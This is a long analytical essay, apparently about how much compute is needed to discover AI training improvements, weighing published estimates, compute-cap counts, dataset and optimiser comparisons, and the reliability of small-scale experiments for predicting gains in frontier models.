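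In September 2026, two researchers published a more direct comparison of the gains from better data and better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training text differed, they compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks instead of by loss.

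At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe to a 3.7-fold increase. That is 3.6 doublings from data and 1.9 from recipes, so data accounts for about two thirds of the doublings. A run of this size costs around $25 at the prices used earlier, so a researcher with a very small budget could have detected both gains.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the separate gains overstate the total, as they did in the ablations. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, while the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

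This result doesn't contradict the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues. Every recipe in the test was a Transformer, and the researchers chose the best model size for each combination, so the comparison leaves out both large scale-dependent steps. In both studies, later changes to the Transformer brought only modest gains in small models. The studies don't show how the 12-fold gain from data compares with the 352-fold gain from the Transformer, because the first is based on benchmark scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the second on loss at 10²² FLOP.

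The benchmarks probably favoured some datasets. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think its specialised text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also did only limited tuning of the learning rate, and some of their estimates rely on extrapolation.

The recipes may help more in larger models, where changes that keep training stable or save memory become essential. Data filtering may help less, because a large model has the capacity to learn from much more poor text than a small one, and strict filtering leaves too little text for a long run. Forethought cites evidence that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds for frontier runs, a researcher using small models would easily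 detect the gain from filtering but overestimate how much it helps at scale.

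## How much compute did the original discoveries use?

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated in 2025 how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining methods. Half took less than 10²¹ FLOP each, which would cost under $2,500 at the prices used earlier. This suggests that researchers can discover a lot with little compute, but the estimates cover only published experiments on methods that succeeded.

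### Barnett's list of 36 methods

Barnett chose two models that their developers had described in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and listed their pretraining methods, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. For each method, Barnett estimated the compute used for every model trained in the original paper, including ablations, and added up the estimates.

| Method | Year | Total FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
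|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.1 years |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.9 years |

DeepSeekMoE is DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The times assume the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

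Nine of the methods took a negligible number of operations to discover. Eight of them, including ZeRO, are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations, and the ninth is a program for splitting text into tokens.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods a legal cap on compute would still have allowed. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. But of the 18 methods that used less than 10²¹ FLOP, six needed far more than eight H100s, mostly because they spread large models over many chips. About 12 methods, or a third of the total, would have fitted under both caps.

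The figure for the hardware cap is also less certain, because Barnett found hardware details for only 23 methods. The 13 methods without these details include nine of the eleven that used the most compute. But a small cluster can run for a long time. As the table shows, eight H100s could do the listed Chinchilla experiments in about a year. Barnett therefore thinks the count overstates how much caps would slow research, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

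### The first experiments with the largest advances

However, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper by Sanderson and colleagues, wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". One critic called this false, saying that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly seven orders of magnitude below the frontier runs of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the first known model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

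We can use the original papers to check how much compute the discoveries used. We calculated the mixture-of-experts figures below by multiplying the number of chips, the training time and the computing speeds that *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* reports for its language models.

| Method | Smallest main run (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
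| Mixture-of-experts (2017) | 6 × 10¹⁷ | about 10²⁰ |
| Multi-query attention (2019) | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ |

The critic's figure is about right. Even the smallest mixture-of-experts run produced a clear result. A language model with 4,096 experts, trained on a collection of news sentences, reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes through the text. The best earlier model used about twelve times as much compute and reached 34.7 after the same number of passes.

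The critic also described 10¹⁹ FLOP as about an hour on one H100, which is too low. The University of Tübingen's *H100* lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, a feature that skips some of the arithmetic, and half that without it. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the run would take 2.8 hours at peak speed and about 7 hours at 40% of peak. This hardly affects the argument, since almost any researcher can still afford seven hours on one chip.

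A bigger problem is that the critic compares experiments from 2017 with frontier runs from 2025. The big Transformer was not a small experiment by the standards of 2017. It used about a fiftieth of the compute of the ConvS2S ensemble for French, one of the most compute-intensive translation systems it competed with. The smallest mixture-of-experts run used about 1/1,900 as much as that ensemble, so it was small even then. Stronger evidence that small experiments could have revealed the Transformer's advantage comes from later work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found it with far less compute than anyone used in 2017.

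The versions in modern models also took more compute to develop. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses in place of multi-query attention, took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeekMoE took about a thousand times as much compute as the largest mixture-of-experts run of 2017, but much of that probably went to confirming the design. Sanderson and colleagues describe one of its experiments, a 16-billion-parameter model that matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 40% of the compute. The critic accepts that the modern versions probably came from larger experiments, but thinks researchers might have found them with small experiments and careful scaling analysis.

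The two sides also mean different things by "large". Josephson suggests that companies find promising methods in "mid-scale" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, without constant frontier runs. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of peak speed do about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/20,000 of Grok 4's training compute. That is a small experiment for a frontier company, but most universities couldn't afford it. The historical record supports the critic on where researchers first detected these advances. Whether the same experiments could have predicted the gains in much larger models is less clear, and Josephson's word "validate" includes making such predictions.

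### What the published totals leave out

Barnett counts only the experiments in each paper. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, reports 18 variations on the base model, but according to its note on contributions, co-author Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". The unpublished experiments could easily have used more compute than the published ones.

Compute is hard to estimate even for the published runs. Vaswani and colleagues estimated it from training time and chip speed. If each of the 18 variations on their base model took as long to train as the base model itself, their method gives about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the variations, the base model and the two big models combined. This is almost three times Barnett's total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Barnett probably calculated the operations from model size and the amount of training text, which leaves out time when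 the chips were idle.

The Chinchilla entry is further off because its total of 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP must leave out the Chinchilla model itself, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation. Leaving it out makes sense when estimating the compute needed to find the rule, but other entries may include similar confirmation runs, so the totals may not be comparable.

Company spending suggests that a large amount of research goes unpublished. All 36 totals add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost less than $4 million at the prices used earlier. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Denain and Wu also found that the final runs of released models took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, so it doesn't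 show how many attempts failed for each one that succeeded. But it is far larger than the published totals, so those totals can't be a good guide to what a company spends on finding new methods.

The next table shows how much these errors matter for Barnett's conclusion. It counts how many methods would fit under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP if the true requirements were higher or lower than the published totals, assuming that the nine negligible requirements stay negligible.

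| True requirement compared with the published total | Methods under 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 11 of 36 |
| 10 times as much | 14 of 36 |
| The same | 18 of 36 |
| A tenth | 24 of 36 |
| A hundredth | 29 of 36 |

The number of methods under the cap changes fairly slowly because their compute totals span more than five orders of magnitude. Even if each method really took a hundred times its published compute, almost a third would still fit under the cap, although most of those have negligible published totals.

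The list also leaves out post-training and the methods that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, which could bias the count in ways that no multiplier corrects. Those companies do the largest experiments, so their unpublished methods may well have needed more compute than the published ones. Of the 18 methods on the list that used less than 10²¹ FLOP, 12 came from industry and six from universities, so compute can't be the only reason companies make so many of the discoveries.

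### Earlier work and methods that nobody found

The compute for a single paper also leaves out the research it builds on. The Transformer drew on earlier work on attention, and mixture-of-experts goes back even further, to 1991. By 2013, researchers had put several mixture layers inside one network. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* argues that nobody had shown a massive improvement before 2017. It attributes this to chips that were poor at choosing between branches of a program, slow connections between chips, and small datasets. Earlier experiments had used at most 600,000 images, too few to train networks with billions of parameters.

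The same paper shows how much the amount of text mattered. On the collection of news sentences, which had about 830 million words, adding experts brought diminishing returns beyond about a billion expert parameters. On a collection of 100 billion words, perplexity kept improving up to 68 billion parameters, where it was 39% lower than for a model with no experts and the same compute per word. If each word took as much compute as in the smallest run described above, a pass through the larger collection took only about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Earlier researchers mainly lacked text and good engineering. A laboratory with plenty of compute but only a small dataset could have missed much of the gain.

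The record of discoveries is subject to *survivorship bias*. It includes mixture-of-experts because that method eventually succeeded, but it omits any good method that looked useless in small experiments and that nobody tried in large ones. If every laboratory tests ideas on small models first and drops the ones that show no promise, every method in a frontier model will have worked in a small experiment, no matter how many good ideas the laboratories dropped. So even if all 36 of Barnett's methods had started in tiny runs, that would not show that small experiments can find most of the useful methods.

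The bias also affects which famous examples people choose. The critic of Josephson's essay points out that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention are unusually large single advances. Such advances are probably easier to notice, so researchers probably found them earlier and with smaller models than they would a typical improvement.

The past record is also biased in the other direction, because companies with plenty of compute have little reason to look for methods they can develop without much of it. Barnett expects that researchers under a strict compute cap would use smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also work on different kinds of methods, including some that mainly help models trained with little compute. The past record doesn't show how many discoveries such an effort would produce.

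### Methods of very unequal value

Barnett's count gives a tokeniser program the same weight as the Transformer. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. Because gains multiply, a tenfold gain is worth about 13 gains of 1.2 times. A compute cap that blocked half the methods could therefore block almost all of the progress or almost none, depending on which half.

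Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain from 2017 to 2023 to two of the methods on the list, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The Transformer experiments would fit easily under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, even if they used ten times the published total. The Chinchilla experiments would exceed the cap a hundredfold, although Porian and colleagues later recovered the rule within it. The methods that fit under the cap therefore account for a larger share of the list when weighted by gain than when simply counted. That difference comes almost entirely from the Transformer, so it is weak evidence about how much compute the next very large discovery will need.

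Two ideas also have two entries each. Training a model to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage has one entry for the original paper and one for DeepSeek's test of the method. Multi-token prediction has one for the original paper and one for DeepSeek's version. All four entries used a lot of compute, so counting each idea once would slightly raise the share of discoveries that used little compute.

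### Whether rising costs show that discoveries need more compute

Excluding the nine methods that used negligible compute, Barnett found that the compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The computing power of the hardware that researchers used grew 2.1-fold a year. Barnett estimates that computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

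One explanation is that researchers have already found the methods that are easy to test, and the remaining ones need larger experiments. Seven of the list's eight entries from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, which offers some support for this. US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips, but it still used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP on its five entries, or about a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute by the usual approximation. It presumably would not have used that much if it had trusted much smaller tests.

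But a company may run a large test to avoid wasting an even larger training run, even if it didn't need the test to find the method. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online publication Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic calls experiments essential before a long pretraining run because "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." This reason for confirming a method applies even when small experiments have already predicted the gain.

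The other explanation is that researchers used more compute because they had more. Lee (2025) estimates that the largest data centre of the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With budgets like these, a researcher's time is often worth more than the compute saved by designing the smallest adequate experiment.

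Later replications suggest that much of the compute was unnecessary in hindsight. Porian and colleagues used about 1/290 of Barnett's compute total for Chinchilla to recover its rule. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains from rotary encoding and the SwiGLU activation function in runs of 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, while the original papers used about 10²⁰ and 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. However, people who repeat a discovery know what to test, while the inventors may have used a good part of their compute to rule out alternatives.

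The growth rate is evidence against the strongest form of the need explanation, which is that discoveries require experiments of a fixed size relative to the frontier. If that were true, the compute used per innovation would have to grow as fast as the compute used in frontier runs, which has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 2.5-fold a year, the compute per innovation roughly halves each year as a share of a frontier run. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two trends cover somewhat different periods and Barnett's is based on only 27 entries. But researchers have apparently kept finding useful methods while their experiments shrank relative to frontier runs.

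The experiments may still become too expensive for outsiders. If Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. 10²⁴ FLOP is a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, but it would cost about $2.5 million at the prices used earlier.

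## How often do small experiments pick the wrong winner?

A small experiment can show a gain that shrinks or disappears in a large model, or miss a gain that only a large model would show. Researchers have measured the error rate best for training data, where experiments using a fiftieth of the target model's compute identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. For optimisers and architectures, most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and it is often unclear whether model size or poor tuning caused the misleading result.

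### How well small models rank datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. They ranked the collections by how well the largest models did on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked how often smaller models gave the same winner for a pair of collections. Comparing models with 150 million parameters, which took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, identified the better collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs. About 60 pairs were therefore wrong, compared with about 150 for guessing.

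Many of the wrong picks were probably only slightly worse than the true winner, because the hardest pairs to rank are those with nearly equal results. The large models' ranking was also noisy. For some collections, the accuracy of repeated 1-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks.

The error rate depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, runs with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute helped predict the winner. That is about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or half a minute on one H800 at the speed assumed earlier. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only runs that picked the winner more often than chance were partly trained versions of the target models.

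Small models are also more informative if researchers record the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of counting right answers. A model that raises this probability from 5% to 10% has improved, even if it still prefers a wrong answer. With such measures, experiments using 0.01% of the target compute picked the right winner more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests that were otherwise far too hard for small models. On two maths benchmarks, accuracy in picking the winner stayed close to chance.

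Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. Extra sizes help only when the curves cross before the target, as in the invented example of Shift and Tilt, where a researcher needed two sizes to see which method would win. Most pairs in the study can't have crossed, because a single size was right 80% of the time. Fitting a curve also adds errors, especially when researchers have to predict the loss and then convert it into benchmark accuracy. The target runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/700,000 of Grok 4's training compute. More curves could cross before the scale of a frontier run, so the 80% may not hold there.

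### Why the learning rate can reverse a ranking

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this common practice is the wrong way to compare datasets, because a company will tune its large model for whichever dataset it chooses. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a public web dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better when the rate was slightly higher.

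Their remedy is to train the small models with a tiny learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model, then again using a 1-billion-parameter model of a different design, tuning the larger model separately for each dataset. When the small model was trained with a standard learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the two rankings differed greatly. With a rate of 10⁻⁵, their rank correlation was above 0.95 (1 means identical rankings).

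A single training step shows why this might work. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

−aη + bη²/2

where a measures how well learning from the training text also improves predictions on the held-out text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 6, while B has a = 0.8 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0097 and B by 0.0079. At η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.08 and B by 0.12. The ranking flips at η = 0.1. With a tiny learning rate, only a matters.

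A model trained this way learns very little, so the test mostly measures how closely a dataset resembles the held-out text. Wang and colleagues prove that the ranking matches the best achievable one, but their proof covers only a simplified kind of network. They also ranked datasets by loss on The Pile, and a dataset that gives low loss on The Pile may not suit the tasks a developer cares about. Lourie and colleagues regard the choice of data as the main gap in small-scale research, because loss is a poor guide to which data is best and benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate.

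### Filters that stop helping

Data filtering is the clearest case in which the right choice changes with compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The loosest filter kept 50% of the text and the strictest 2%. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as needed.

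The unfiltered text was the worst choice with little compute but the best with the most compute. A model with 15 million parameters never reached the point where the ranking changed with any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. A researcher who used only models of that size would have had no sign that it would.

When Mohri and colleagues added pages with shuffled words to the training data, the smallest model got worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it did without those pages. They suggest that a large model can keep good and bad text apart, while a small one lacks the spare capacity to do so.

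The larger the supply of text, the more compute it takes for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text from a standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample (about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP), three passes through 2 billion tokens (about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and ten passes through 10 billion (about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP). For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the projected crossover is near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known run. This figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude, but filtering probably still helps today's frontier models, so a small experiment that favours filtering gives the right answer for now.

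Developers can also reproduce a large run's shortage of text in small runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters. Beam's final run used 5.7 trillion tokens of science and technical text from a supply of 2.7 trillion, so it used each token about twice. A run a thousandth as long would need 5.7 billion tokens and could take them from the full supply without repeating any. That would make a small, high-quality source look better than it is for the final run. Reflection AI therefore shrinks the supply in proportion, to 2.7 billion tokens in this example, so that the small run repeats it as often as the large one.

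### Optimisers whose gains shrank

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its parameters. The standard one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon, Soap and Shampoo compute the changes to a whole matrix of parameters together. Papers introducing a new optimiser often claim that it trains a model with half the tokens AdamW needs.

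*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten other optimisers with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that many of the twofold speedups reported in earlier papers came from weak baselines. Several papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best optimisers were 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 of the runs predicts that Muon, one of the ten, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

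A comparison can mislead even when the baseline has been tuned. Sophia's inventors tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. Wen and colleagues found no significant gain from Sophia, another optimiser, in models below 500 million parameters.

The winner also depended on the amount of training text and the batch size. Muon was best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount of text, while Soap and another optimiser, Kron, were better at eight times. A separate group found that an optimiser called Mars beat Muon in small models with batches of at most 100,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 and found the opposite. They suspect that hardware explains the difference in batch size, since a laboratory with a few chips has little reason to use large batches.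 A small laboratory could therefore pick the wrong optimiser for a large cluster even if model size made no difference.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the gains have to shrink as models grow. The researchers tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model and used theoretical rules to adjust the settings for larger ones. Muon, Soap and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared.

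| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Gain in the smallest model | 1.3 to 1.4 | About 1.4 |
| Gain in the largest model | About 1.1 | About 1.4 |
| Settings for the largest model | Formula fitted to smaller models | Theoretical scaling rules |
| Tokens per batch | At least 400,000 | 120,000 |

These gains are so small that slight mistakes in tuning can hide them. In language models, loss can fall as slowly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. The next table uses this exponent to convert gains in compute into differences in loss.

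| Gain in compute | Difference in loss |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.24% |
| 1.1 | 0.48% |
| 1.4 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 11% |

If a poor choice of settings raises the loss of a new optimiser by 1.7%, a true gain of 1.4 disappears completely.

Tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. Wen and colleagues searched carefully at every size up to about 500 million parameters and still saw the gain fall to about 1.3. At 1.2 billion, they relied on their fitted formula and checked it with a full search only for AdamW, so tuning could more easily explain the later part of the decline than the earlier part. Their gain of 1.1 also comes from models trained on up to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. Both studies stop below 1.5 billion parameters, so neither can establish what happens at the frontier.

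### Architecture changes that disappointed or surprised

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer in one shared set-up. Most did not improve it meaningfully, and those that did were mostly minor or came from people using the same software. The other changes failed to transfer between set-ups even at similar model sizes, which is a reason to doubt the original experiments before anyone trains a larger model. The same problem might explain some of the ideas that OpenAI's Alex Paino, in the remark quoted by Epoch AI, described as good only at small scale.

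MiniMax's experience in 2025 is a better example of a problem caused by scale. The company had built an earlier model mostly from linear attention, which uses less compute than full attention because it avoids comparing every token with every other. The design had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but larger models that used it showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning, so MiniMax returned to full attention for its M2 model. Better tuning of the small models would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, because small models could not do such tasks well enough for a difference to show.

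Small runs can also undervalue a change. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle et al., 2024) found that multi-token prediction did not help its smallest models with programming problems. But its 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. The paper suggests that researchers had largely overlooked the idea because it only helps at scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al.) compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with model size.

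Some gains grow so slowly with compute that it hardly matters whether small runs reveal the growth. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares an ordinary Transformer with one that grows during training. On one dataset, the fitted exponents are 0.1113 and 0.1168. By the algebra used earlier for the LSTM, the gain grows roughly as C^0.05, so a thousand times more compute makes it only about 1.4 times as large. The gap between the exponents is almost the same on a second dataset, which is some evidence that it is real, but an error of 0.005 in one exponent could hide nearly all of it.

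### Testing each change at several sizes

Developers reduce these errors by testing every change on a *scaling ladder*, a series of models of increasing size. Reflection AI's ladder for Beam runs from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The company first fits a scaling law to the losses of the existing recipe,

L = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. If a changed recipe then reaches loss L with compute C, its compute-equivalent gain is

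((L − c)/a)^(1/b) / C

Suppose the old recipe follows the scaling law used earlier, L = 1.7 + (C/10²⁰)^(−0.06). At 10²⁰ FLOP its loss is 2.70. If a changed recipe reaches 2.69 with the same compute, the old one would need 0.99^(−1/0.06) = 1.18 times as much compute to match it, so the gain in compute efficiency is 18%.

Reflection AI accepts a change only if it improves efficiency reliably across the ladder without harming stability or benchmark results. It treats differences below 5% as noise. In the example, 5% corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.003. The threshold helps the company avoid changes that only appear to work, but it also excludes small real gains. Ten independent changes worth 4% each would together improve efficiency by a factor of 1.48, but a team that tested them one at a time would reject them all.

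Periodically, the company combines many accepted changes and trains the next size up to see whether they work together. This addresses the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between separate gains. The finished model matched its predicted loss. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 6,000 times as much as the smallest model on the ladder needed, if every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

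Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. On the same assumption, a run of that size takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and costs roughly $4,000 at the prices used earlier. But Lourie and colleagues found clear scaling laws starting at 4 million parameters. Tuning may explain the difference. Lourie and colleagues tried hundreds of settings for each small model, while Reflection AI used a formula to set the learning rate for each size. Reflection AI also tested mixture-of-experts models and changes to data, which may need larger models.

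A careful comparison at small sizes also takes a fair amount of compute. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,535 models to compare two placements of the normalisation layers. They calculated that this took about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model. The field had taken nearly three years to settle the same question.

### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

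Developers can't try hundreds of settings on a frontier model, so they need rules for adjusting them. The best-known set of rules, the *maximal update parametrisation* (µP), keeps each training step's effect on a layer's output about the same however wide the layer is.

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the error signal. Each output of a layer is a sum over its d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The changes to these d weights tend to push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about η × d. To keep that total constant as d grows, η has to shrink as 1/d.

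Suppose the best learning rate for a model of width 256 is 0.008. For a model of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide, the rule gives

0.008 × 256/4,096 = 0.0005

If a researcher kept 0.008, each step would change the outputs about 16 times too much. Training might then become unstable, which would make a good method look bad only in the larger model.

The rule depends on the optimiser. For Muon, the learning rate should grow with √(outputs/inputs), which is 1 for a square matrix of any size. Applying Adam's rule to Muon in the example would make the learning rate 16 times too low. Qiu and colleagues found that *weight decay*, which pulls the parameters towards zero at each step, should be inversely proportional to width for every optimiser they tested. Software commonly multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so AdamW's weight decay shrinks automatically as its learning rate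 shrinks with width. Muon's stays the same unless the researcher changes it. A comparison with identical settings can therefore increasingly favour AdamW as models grow.

When Qiu and colleagues scaled both of Muon's settings by the rule used for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Wen and colleagues measured a similar gain, though they had not used this rule.

µP has limits of its own. It comes from the mathematics of extremely wide networks, and some of the newer optimisers behave differently at realistic widths. Qiu and colleagues had to modify them, for example by dividing each matrix into blocks of fixed size, before the best learning rate stayed put. An earlier and larger study found that µP can set Adam's learning rate considerably too high when the amount of training text also grows. They therefore advise checking the rule if the width changes by more than a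 factor of ten.

The alternative is to fit a formula to tuned small models. Reflection AI's formula sets the learning rate based on model size, the number of tokens and the batch size. The learning rate doubles when the batch is four times as large and roughly halves when there are ten times as many tokens.

### Predicting instability and loss

Large runs sometimes fail because training becomes unstable, and this instability may never appear in a small run with good settings. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) showed that raising the learning rate can provoke some of these failures in small models. They studied two known problems, in which the attention scores or the final outputs grow too large. Both appeared in small models at high learning rates, and the remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones.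 A team can therefore test a remedy with little compute. Beam includes one of these remedies, which normalises the queries and keys before the model compares them.

This works only for problems that someone already knows how to provoke. Reflection AI reports that the routing of tokens to experts can become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training. Short runs could easily miss this instability.

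When training is stable, developers can forecast a single recipe's loss from much smaller training runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI used a formula of the same form as Reflection AI's.

Comparing long forecasts for two recipes is much riskier. Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fitted a scaling law to separate sets of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, which determines the winner at large enough scales. Predicting abilities is even harder. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of benchmark tasks.

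### How much scale dependence is really bad tuning

Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and counted how many brought the model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding one such setting, a researcher needs 37 random tries for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

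Tuning can make an optimiser's constant gain appear to grow or shrink with scale. If the inventor of an optimiser tunes it carefully and leaves the old one with default settings, the defaults will hurt the old one most in small models. The new optimiser's advantage will therefore look large there and shrink as the models grow. If a sceptic instead gives the new optimiser settings that suit the old one, it will look poor in small models and improve with size. Copying settings from a small model to larger ones does the most harm in the largest models, because the settings become less suitable as the gap in size widens.

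Several of the cases above are hard to explain by poor tuning. Mohri and colleagues tuned the training length and weight decay for each model, and unfiltered text still went from worst to best. MiniMax's problem concerned tasks that its small models could barely do. But poor tuning partly explains Kaplan's rule, and it may explain much of the decline in optimiser gains.

Large gains are also much harder to miss. A tuning mistake that doubles the compute a method needs would turn a true 1.4x gain into an apparent loss, but would only reduce an 8x gain to 4x. Forethought similarly argues that at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. Small experiments are therefore most likely to pick the wrong winner among modest improvements, which are also the most common kind.

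Using a method successfully in a large model does not show how much it helped. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a version of Muon. This confirms that Muon works at that size, but without a matching AdamW run, nobody can tell whether it saved 30% of the compute, 10% or none.

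## Could automated researchers find most future gains with cheap experiments?

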